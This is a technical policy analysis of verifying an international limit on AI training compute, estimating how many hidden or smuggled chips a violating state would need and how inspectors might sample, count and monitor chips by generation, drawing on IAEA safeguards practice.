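Four years of growth at 36% a year makes chips 3.4 times as fast, so a run of fixed size needs less than a third as many chips. Algorithmic progress reduces the size of the run. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls 81-fold in four years. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would then take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2030. An agreement that still banned only runs above 10^25 FLOP would let anyone train that model legally.

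The two effects multiply. The table shows how many chips are needed in 2030 to train, within 90 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | FLOP needed in 2030 | A100s | Rubins | 2030 chips, on the 36% trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10,300 | 800 | 240 |
| 1.5× | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2,040 | 160 | 46 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^23 | 127 | 10 | 3 |

Better algorithms help even a party that cannot obtain new chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 127 A100s could do in 2030 what takes 10,300 today. Those 127 chips, a model released ten years earlier, would fit in 16 ordinary servers.

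Researchers disagree about whether progress is that fast. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year. Over four years, that interval implies a gain of between 11-fold and nearly 800-fold.

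Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the run. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and surveyed published results for others. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or less than about 1.5-fold a year. The earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, so it is modest in small runs and very large at the frontier.

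If future innovations, like the transformer, help larger runs more, a hidden stock of fixed size will gain less from them than open developers whose runs keep growing. Assuming a gain of 1.5-fold a year would still be risky for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which is vastly larger than the experiments behind that figure. Both papers also cover progress only up to 2023, before developers made large gains by training models to reason. A cautious verifier should plan for a threefold gain each year, and lower the figure only if the agreement also restrains research on algorithms.

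### Falling behind the frontier

A fixed stock of chips can become more useful in absolute terms and still fall further behind the frontier. Today, 3,250 H100s can complete about 1/25 of a frontier training run in 90 days. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2030, and the same stock could then complete only about 1/16,000 of a run in 90 days.

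A government could open the gap sooner. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that a US national project could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, draw 7.4 GW and cost about the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak. One of their supporting calculations, which gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, assumes that FP8 doubles training speed. If FP8 made training only 1.5 times as fast, the result would fall to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. They also acknowledge that a developer needs time for experiments before such a large run, however many chips it has.

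No known site is close to that size. Epoch AI estimates the largest, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, Hyperion could then perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, still more than a thousand times what the hidden H100s could do in 90 days.

The widening gap offers some comfort to a government that mainly fears losing a race, because a rival with a few thousand hidden chips is unlikely to overtake developers with millions. It offers no protection against dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon once its training reached 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then in about two years the hidden H100s could train such a model within 90 days.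 It would be no less dangerous because others had trained much larger ones.

While open developers are free to keep building, they may be able to use their better models for defence, for example to design vaccines or find security flaws first. But an agreement that caps training stops the open frontier from growing. The hidden stock then no longer falls further behind, and the parties lose any defensive help that more advanced models would have provided.

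### Production caps and design bans

The parties could also try to slow the supply of faster chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which (Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues) include production caps. They consider even a complete halt feasible, because so few factories make advanced chips and their memory.

A cap on chip sales reduces how much computing power can leak. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, sales from 2027 to 2030 will total about 63 times those of 2026. If the cap held yearly sales at the 2026 level, they would total four times the 2026 figure. If the same small fraction leaked in both cases, a violator would get about one sixteenth as much computing power under the cap.

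Production caps are much better suited to agreements with high compute thresholds, unless tracking is good enough to keep losses far below one chip in a thousand. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei implies that NVIDIA is producing at least 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If one chip in a thousand went missing, the loss would be about 22,000 H100-equivalents a year, nearly seven times the minimum stock for a 10^25 FLOP training run. To keep four years of such losses below that minimum, output would have to be capped at about 800,000 H100-equivalents a year, less than 4% of NVIDIA's 2026 production. For 10^26 FLOP, the cap could be ten times higher.

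The cap also has to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. If it limited only the number of packages, manufacturers would have an incentive to make each one faster, and on the 36% trend the same number of packages would have 3.4 times the computing power in 2030.

A ban on designs faster than Rubin would keep the minimum stock for 10^25 FLOP at 800 chips in 2030, rather than 130 to 250, so a violator would have to hide three to six times as many chips. Algorithmic progress would cancel that increase in 13 to 20 months if efficiency tripled each year, or in about three to four and a half years if it grew 1.5-fold each year. A design ban is therefore much more useful in an agreement that also slows algorithmic research.

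The ban would also have to cover low-precision formats, or manufacturers could keep raising FP4 speed alone, as NVIDIA did with the B300. A limit on each package would also do little if manufacturers put more packages on a board, as NVIDIA reportedly plans to do with Rubin Ultra. The parties could avoid this by limiting the speed of each die and capping total output.

Either measure would meet strong commercial resistance. NVIDIA has already committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in the financial year that begins in early 2027. By making chips scarcer, a cap would probably also raise the price of old ones, encouraging owners to keep them running and smugglers to sell them. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips have already agreed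 to pay up to twice their original rate, even though newer chips are on sale.

A cap could also become harder to enforce over a longer period. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, but that this could change if falling thresholds made simpler chips enough for a violation. Such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first.

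## Estimating what an undeclared stock could contain

Public records would probably leave about a million H100-equivalents of AI chips without a known owner, or 5% of those sold by the end of 2025. Most are likely to be in ordinary use, but together they are about 300 times the minimum stock needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. To estimate how many chips a party could be hiding, a verifier starts with production and subtracts every chip it can account for. The remainder is small compared with production, so a modest error in the production figure can double it or reduce it to zero. The verifier also needs to know when the chips disappeared, because that limits how fast they can be.

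### Chips made, by generation

For each generation, the calculation is

possible hidden stock = chips made − chips that known owners can account for − other chips that inspectors locate − chips broken or destroyed

The verifier should subtract a chip in a declared Microsoft data centre only once, even though both its owner and its location are known. Verifiers should also keep separate totals for each chip generation so that inspectors know what to look for, because a gap of 1,000 H100-equivalents could be about 3,200 A100s or 440 B200s.

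Chipmakers seldom publish unit sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database describes estimating NVIDIA's by taking the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splitting it among chip models using remarks to investors, and dividing each part by an average price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips, which makes 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000 but 5 million at $25,000. NVIDIA says it had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025.

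| Generation | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents (millions) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, A800) | 0.75–1.1 | 0.32 | 0.24–0.36 | One year's sales, to January 2023 |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 4–4.3 | 1 | 4–4.3 | Sales outside China to October 2025 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5–3 | 2.3 | 5.8–6.8 | Sales outside China to October 2025 |
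| Google TPUs | Several models | Varies | 3.1–4.5 | Google's own stock at the end of 2025 |

The Ampere row is a rough estimate that divides NVIDIA's AI computing revenue for that year, $11.3 billion, by Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip. It counts the first H100 sales as A100s and leaves out A100s sold in other years. NVIDIA has shipped the A100 since June 2020, but Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022. A verifier who relied on that database would undercount A100s and could overlook a hidden stock of them.

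A small error in the production total can change the result of the subtraction a lot, as the Blackwell figures show. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, gave a total of 6 million, but he was counting dies, which makes 3 million chips. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 2.54 million. The difference of 460,000 chips equals about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole stock without a known owner. Revenue estimates are therefore far too coarse to reveal a few thousand missing chips. A verifier needs shipment records from NVIDIA and its manufacturers to find them.

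Older TPUs are easier to trace because Google was the only direct buyer until 2026. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI expects that to change as outside customers such as Anthropic buy them. TPU shipments are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and arranges their production, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

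### Tracing chips to their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten carried out a simple version of this subtraction in July 2026, using Epoch AI's data.

| Group | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total made | 20.2 | 100% |

They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the first row, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This is their judgement rather than the result of a count.

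Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of the total, close to the share of the world's AI computing power that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives for China, just over 5%. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that all sales by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The missing million could therefore be about 440,000 B200s. It could not be mainly A100s, because that would take more than 3 million of them.

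Tracing can quickly account for most AI chips because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone holds about a quarter. But sales records showing that a company bought the chips are less reassuring if its own government is the suspected violator, since that government might be able to requisition them.

### Why an untraced chip is usually not a hidden one

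An untraced chip is one whose owner analysts haven't identified, often because the owner is too small to appear in financial reports or news coverage. A hidden chip is one that somebody is keeping from inspectors. A regional cloud company's 500 H100s may be untraced today, and the company may still declare all of them on the first day of an agreement.

Many chips that have been sold are also not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that installation takes three months. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished data centres, where inspectors who visited only working data centres would miss them.

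Broken chips make less difference. Epoch AI's sales totals don't deduct retired chips, but at the loss rates of 3% to 9% a year estimated earlier, a stock would lose only 6% to 17% of its chips over two years of use.

Chips can also be unlocated without being hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cited a figure of 15% for the share of chips at sites that Epoch AI had located. After Epoch AI expanded its search, its *AI data centers* put the share at 44%, at 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December, the *Methodology* for the same database gave 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the increase from 15% probably came from looking harder for sites that nobody had tried to conceal. More than half of the world's AI computing power may still be at unlocated sites, although well-known companies own much of it.

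The opposite error is more dangerous, because a chip with a known owner can still be missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, discusses Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China. Sales records alone would still have traced all 136,000 to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the unaccounted million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but cases like this could mean the true limit is higher.

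### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI used two approaches to estimate it.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled chips on indictments and news reports, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The largest case is an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. Epoch AI discounts these figures for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming 10%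 detection gives a total eight times as large as assuming 80%.

The other estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000, and then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an even wider interval.

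Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, which makes the combined interval narrower than either one. Some of that extra precision is spurious because the two estimates include some of the same chips and news reports. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. It built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, whose method Epoch AI also followed for its dealer calculation. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

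Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of the central smuggling estimate. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large.

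A verifier should not add the 660,000 smuggled chips to the million without a known owner. The smuggled chips are already in the production total, because NVIDIA or a server maker sold each of them to someone. Many were probably among the 3.36 million with small or unknown owners, and others may have been counted as belonging to companies that analysts had traced.

Smuggled chips are also not necessarily hidden from an inspector in China. Smugglers conceal them from US officials, but selling them inside China is legal, and some buyers are ordinary companies that could declare them if Beijing joined an agreement. Inspectors could use estimates of how much computing power China uses to check whether such declarations were complete. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents based on demand, while Epoch AI's figures for legal and smuggled chips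 at the end of 2025 add up to only about 1.8 million. The difference is again as large as the entire stock without a known owner, though different dates and definitions may explain much of it.

### The covert project in Plan A

The most detailed public estimate of a future hidden stock is part of Plan A, a scenario for a US-China deal that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict. Both countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find the existing ones, and finally move all of them into data centres that the other side can audit.

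*Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten summary of a scenario he helped write, describes how the parties would find existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the parties would use customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project expects this to locate 98.5% of all chips. The plan then assumes the worst case, that a rival has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train dangerous military AI.

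The project estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval), assuming that China carries out the diversion competently and the United States enforces its side competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. The scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. That world total is plausible because it requires the stock to grow only 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2025, slightly slower than sales have grown recently.

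The assumption of competent enforcement is optimistic by past standards. Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate is 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is imperfect, because smuggling on that scale left evidence, whereas Plan A counts only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous proof. But it still suggests Plan A's range would be too low if enforcement stayed as it was in 2024 and 2025.

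Alexander's summary applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, but the project's range is a share of the world's chips. China holds between 5% and 10% of the world's AI computing power, depending on whether one uses Epoch AI's ownership data or its newer import data. A hidden stock of 1.4% of the world's total would therefore equal between 14% and 28% of China's own, a far larger share hidden from the United States than Alexander's summary suggests.

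Some critics think the scenario overstates the threat from covert projects. They argue that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to build the AI it forbids, and that spies would probably find a large project. The usual reply is that each side would still gain power by building AI slightly more capable than the deal allows, however dangerous it thinks AI is. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own team disagreed about covert projects and that further work could improve the estimate considerably.

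According to Alexander, the project calculates that a party with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. This estimate is for a whole research programme competing against far larger ones, and it depends on slowing research on algorithms, whose results can leak to a hidden project. It does not cover how soon the same chips could complete one forbidden training run. Plan A can therefore work despite a hidden stock that would defeat a simple ban on runs above a fixed number of FLOP.

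### Hidden before an agreement or diverted afterwards

A stock hidden before an agreement can contain only chips that were on sale at the time. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Apart from a few early samples, any NVIDIA chips hidden before then must be Blackwells or older.

Diverted chips can be among the newest on the market. The alleged Supermicro scheme was diverting B200s by April 2025, only a few months after NVIDIA began shipping them.

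| Year | Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.7 |

The number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds, but their total computing power tripled because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. An inspectorate that tracked only the number of missing chips would have badly underestimated the growth in computing power.

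A small yearly diversion of chips can eventually match a large initial stock. Suppose one party hides 100,000 H100s when an agreement begins and loses 3% of them a year, leaving about 89,000 after four years. Another party hides nothing at first but diverts 5,000 Rubins a year. After four years, its 20,000 Rubins equal about 81,000 H100s at 16 bits, or 140,000 if both parties train in their chips' best formats. If the second party switched to faster chips as they came out, it would overtake the first sooner.

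The two cases also leave different evidence. Chips hidden beforehand show up as gaps in old sales records, which may be incomplete, so inspectors have to reconstruct events that nobody was monitoring. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, a diverted one should soon show up as missing from the register. Without such tracking, the diversion may be discovered late. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high detection rate partly because catching a smuggler once can expose years of earlier shipments, but by then the buyer may have finished its training run.

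### From hidden stock to training time

The next table gives the covert training time for a run of 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation at 16 bits. The last three columns show how much sooner the run could finish if the same stock consisted of one type of chip training in its shortest number format.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents at 16 bits) | Days at 16 bits | H100s in FP8 | B200s in FP4 | Rubins in FP4 |
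|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 293 | 190 | 139 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| 500,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A party with 10,000 H100-equivalents would not finish the training run within the 90-day window, whichever type of chip it used. A party with 100,000 would finish at least two months before the window closed. The covert project in Plan A would need less than a week.

These times assume that all the chips can work together, which becomes harder to arrange in secret as the stock grows. By the rated figures used earlier, enough B200s to equal 500,000 H100s would draw about 470 MW. The owner would have to hide one site of that size or connect dozens of small ones, and slow links between sites would lengthen the run. A party may therefore own far more hidden chips than it can use at once.

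Inspectors would still have to account for almost every chip. At 16 bits, 32,500 H100-equivalents can complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To be sure that fewer than this were missing, inspectors would have to account for 99.84% of the 20.2 million made by the end of 2025. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for 99.98%. Accounting for 98.5% would leave about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in ten days if one party held them all. In 2029, with 200 million in the world, the same percentage would leave 3 million, enough to complete the run in a day.

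## Deciding which chip generations to verify first

Inspectors with limited time should usually start with the newest chips, because a violator needs fewer of them. At 16 bits, 1,430 B200s or 10,300 A100s can complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the parties to an agreement declared a million A100s and five million B200s, losing track of about 1% of the A100s or 0.03% of the B200s would leave enough chips unaccounted for to do such a run. Old chips are harder to trace, though, so inspectors who leave them until last may need years to rule out a violation.

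### How the IAEA sets its inspection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium and plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. It can't account for every gram, so it concentrates on significant quantities. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

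The IAEA's standard agreement with governments left such terms undefined. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts worked on them for several years and in 1977 proposed figures for the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. An AI agreement would need figures for the same four things.

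The time allowed depends on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. The IAEA's glossary estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The 2001 edition, which the 2022 edition replaced, also listed target detection times.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Target detection time in 2001 |
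|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the target was longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still find a theft too late.

The minimum stock of AI chips corresponds to the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, and the covert training time corresponds to the conversion time. Estimates in both fields assume a well-prepared violator, who already has a bomb design in the nuclear case and a working data centre in the AI case.

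The comparison is limited because the IAEA's significant quantities did not change between the 2001 and 2022 editions, whereas the minimum stock of NVIDIA's latest chips fell from 10,300 A100s to 800 Rubins in six years. Also, extra plutonium lets a country make more bombs, while extra chips let a party finish the same training run sooner, in a tenth of the time if it has ten times as many. An AI agreement therefore has to set its quantity and its deadline together.

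Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them. A plant that processes plutonium powder or solution always has some measurement error, so its records never exactly match its stock. The IAEA expects no such difference at sites that hold only countable items, and it investigates any that appears. Inspectors can likewise require an explanation for every missing chip.

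### How many chips inspectors have to check

The share of a declared stock that inspectors must account for is

required coverage = 1 − minimum stock ÷ declared stock

This is 98.97% for a million A100s (1 − 10,300 ÷ 1,000,000) and 99.97% for five million B200s. Both stock sizes are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip to test whether a declaration is true. They can pick entries at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If enough chips are missing to matter, a large enough sample will probably include one of them. The IAEA calculates the sample size as

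sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of declared items, D is the smallest number of missing items that inspectors need to detect, and β is the chance of overlooking the shortfall. With β at 5%, the formula gives 291 A100s and 10,464 B200s. The B200 sample is 36 times as large because the shortfall makes up a 36 times smaller share of the stock.

| Chip and format | Declared stock | Minimum stock for 10^25 FLOP | Required coverage | Sample for 95% detection | Sample if the limit is 10^24 FLOP |
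|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16 bits | 1 million | 10,300 | 98.97% | 291 | 2,900 |
| B200, 16 bits | 5 million | 1,430 | 99.97% | 10,464 | 104,000 |
| B200, FP4 | 5 million | 680 | 99.99% | 22,000 | 215,000 |

The formula is a close approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that its result is never more than three items above the exact answer in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards, and the same is true for the two 16-bit samples at 10^25 FLOP. The formula also assumes that every item counts equally, but *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* points out that the actual amount of nuclear material varies from item to item. Chips of one model are nearly identical, so the assumption is safe if inspectors sample each model separately.

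Inspectors also have to spread the sample across thousands of racks, because a party might remove whole racks, and 20 racks hold a minimum stock. Checking every chip in about 145 randomly chosen racks of 72 would cover the same 10,464 B200s much more quickly, but with about 69,000 racks in total, the selection would include one of those 20 only about 4% of the time.

Even if nobody cheated, poor records would make some chips appear to be missing. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, inspectors would find about ten chips missing from the B200 sample. Across the whole stock, the errors would affect 5,000 chips, more than three times the minimum stock. Inspectors would have to resolve nearly all of these cases before they could rule out a violation.

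The 95% figure is a choice. In 2001 the IAEA used 90% as its high level of detection probability and 20% as its low one. Those levels would reduce the B200 sample to about 8,000 and 780 chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that science can narrow such choices but cannot settle them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation.

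### Shortfalls that add up

A separate allowance for each generation would be too generous. Suppose 9,000 A100s and 1,300 B200s are missing. Each number is below the minimum stock for that chip, but together they amount to 1.8 minimum stocks, enough to complete 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days if the chips can work together. The test has to cover all generations at once:

missing A100s ÷ 10,300 + missing H100s ÷ 3,250 + missing B200s ÷ 1,430 + missing Rubins ÷ 800 < 1

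These divisors are for 16-bit training. A cautious inspectorate would use the smaller minimum stocks for each chip's fastest format.

Random sampling still works when the missing chips are of different types. If a party removed half a minimum stock of A100s and half a minimum stock of B200s, the sample of each type would have a 22% chance of failing to detect the shortfall. The chance that both would fail is 5% (22% of 22%), the same as for a full minimum stock of one type. Mixed shortfalls become a problem only when inspectors accept known gaps because each looks small. Such gaps also add up over time, so if inspectors wrote off 800 missing B200s every year, the total would exceed a minimum stock in the second year.

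### What sampling can't find

Sampling tests only the declared chips. A party that owned 1,010,300 A100s and declared a million could pass an inspection of every declared chip and still have 10,300 left, enough for the run.

The IAEA had a similar experience. Until the early 1990s, its inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities were found in countries that had accepted full inspections. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors more information and access. Detecting undeclared material anywhere in a country is now one of the agency's three main objectives under full inspection agreements.

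Inspectors can't sample undeclared chips because they have no list to sample from. They have to rely on production and sales records, intelligence and informants, and the uncertainty in those records is far larger than a minimum stock. A good sampling result for declared chips is therefore necessary, but inspectors must also look for undeclared ones, which is harder.

### How often to check

A check helps only if it comes early enough. As Daley puts it, a regime that detects a forbidden run after the model exists "provides information, not a warning". If a party removes chips just after an inspection, the others will not notice until the next one, so

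time between checks + time to respond < covert training time

If a training run takes 90 days and a response takes 30, inspectors would have to check at least every 60 days. But the run takes 90 days only if the party removes exactly one minimum stock. With 14,300 B200s, it would finish in nine days. Inspectors who came on random dates, once a month on average, would have only about a one-in-four chance of arriving during those nine days, and even if they did, the 30-day response would come too late.

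Periodic checks therefore suit small stocks spread over many sites, while large data centres also need monitoring between visits. The IAEA does this with cameras and with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors could seal server racks in the same way, which would also save them from recounting chips that nobody had touched.

### Which tools work on old chips

Counting chips in person works for every generation. MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart suggests that inspectors could count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras during visits like those under the START nuclear treaties. MIRI expects these visits could begin almost immediately with current technology, if governments grant access.

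Sales records and serial numbers also need no new hardware. Inspectors can use a serial number to match a chip to its sale and to avoid counting it twice at different sites. The records are probably weakest for A100s, which have had the most time to change hands. Chips made after an agreement starts can be registered at the factory.

A remote location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a server. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means it travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. The chip has to sign its replies with a secret key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart say that this needs either newly made chips or a second processor added beside an existing one, and that current chips probably don't protect the key well enough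 against a government. The chip must also be switched on and connected, so an old chip that doesn't reply could be broken, in storage or hidden.

With on-chip attestation, the chip issues a signed statement about the software it is running, which inspectors can compare with what the owner declared. This would build mainly on Confidential Computing, a feature NVIDIA introduced with the H100, so A100s lack it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think on-chip features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what chips are doing. But several problems remain unsolved, such as how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Hopper and Blackwell chips therefore have some of the necessary parts but not a system that rival governments could trust, and chips that prove too insecure may have to be replaced.

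For A100s, external devices are more promising. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Engineers could add some versions of both to existing machines, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Inspectors would also need small computing clusters, trusted by both sides, to rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed finding or building suitable taps and sensors as an open problem.

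| Tool | A100 | H100 and later | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and serial numbers | Probably patchy | Better, and complete for chips tracked from the factory | Companies' cooperation |
| Counts, seals and cameras | Works | Works | Access to sites |
| Remote location checks | Needs an added processor | Needs an added processor or a new chip design | Protection against tampering by a state |
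| On-chip attestation | Lacks Confidential Computing | Partly built in | Security that rival states can trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Can be added | Can be added | Tested devices and trusted clusters |
| Shutdown or destruction | Works | Works | Owners' consent or a legal order |

### A test on chips older than the A100

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher estimated from outside the size of training runs on two V100s, the generation before the A100. The researcher took the energy the chips used, subtracted the energy they would use when idle and a fixed overhead, and divided the rest by the energy needed per operation. Of 88 small training jobs of known size, the researcher used two thirds to set the constants and the rest to test the estimates.

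The median error was 12.9% with power readings alone. Adding measurements of memory activity and traffic between chips raised it to 15.1%. A small neural network that combined all the readings had the lowest error, at 10.4%. The power-only result is encouraging for old chips because a power meter is much easier to install than a network tap.

The estimates were less reliable when the researcher tried to distort them. The median error rose to about 25% under the strongest strategy, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. If errors never exceeded that, a run that appeared to use 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP could have used 10^24. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to investigate every run that appeared to use more than 5.9 × 10^23, including many legal ones.

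The experiment's conditions were also very different from those in a real data centre. It used two chips and random text, it read power from the chips' own sensors, and one person acted as both inspector and violator. Every job ran in 16 bits. On a B200, inspectors would also have to find out how much of the work used 8 or 4 bits, because the energy per operation depends on the format. The method is therefore likely to work better on A100s than on the chips that can train fastest. Even on A100s, the worst-case calculation by Kimpson and colleagues suggests that power readings need support from other checks.

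### The case for starting with the newest chips

Five million B200s are enough for about 3,500 minimum stocks for a run of 10^25 FLOP, while a million A100s are enough for 97. If the same share of each were missing, B200s would account for 97% of the missing computing power. The missing share of A100s would have to be 36 times that of B200s to account for as much missing computing power.

Known losses of new chips are already large enough to make this unlikely. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that about 140,000 Blackwell chips reached China illegally in 2025. At the B200's speed, those chips equal 98 minimum stocks, about as many as in the whole illustrative stock of A100s. Many of their owners might declare them under an agreement, but inspectors would have to find out whether they had.

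New chips are also quicker to verify. Most are in large data centres with well-known owners, so inspectors can account for tens of thousands in a single visit. Each month that chips leave the factory untracked adds to the number that inspectors will later have to trace from records.

The main drawback is political. Daley warns that monitoring compliance can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. The newest data centres hold the most valuable secrets of this kind, so governments may resist inspections there the longest.

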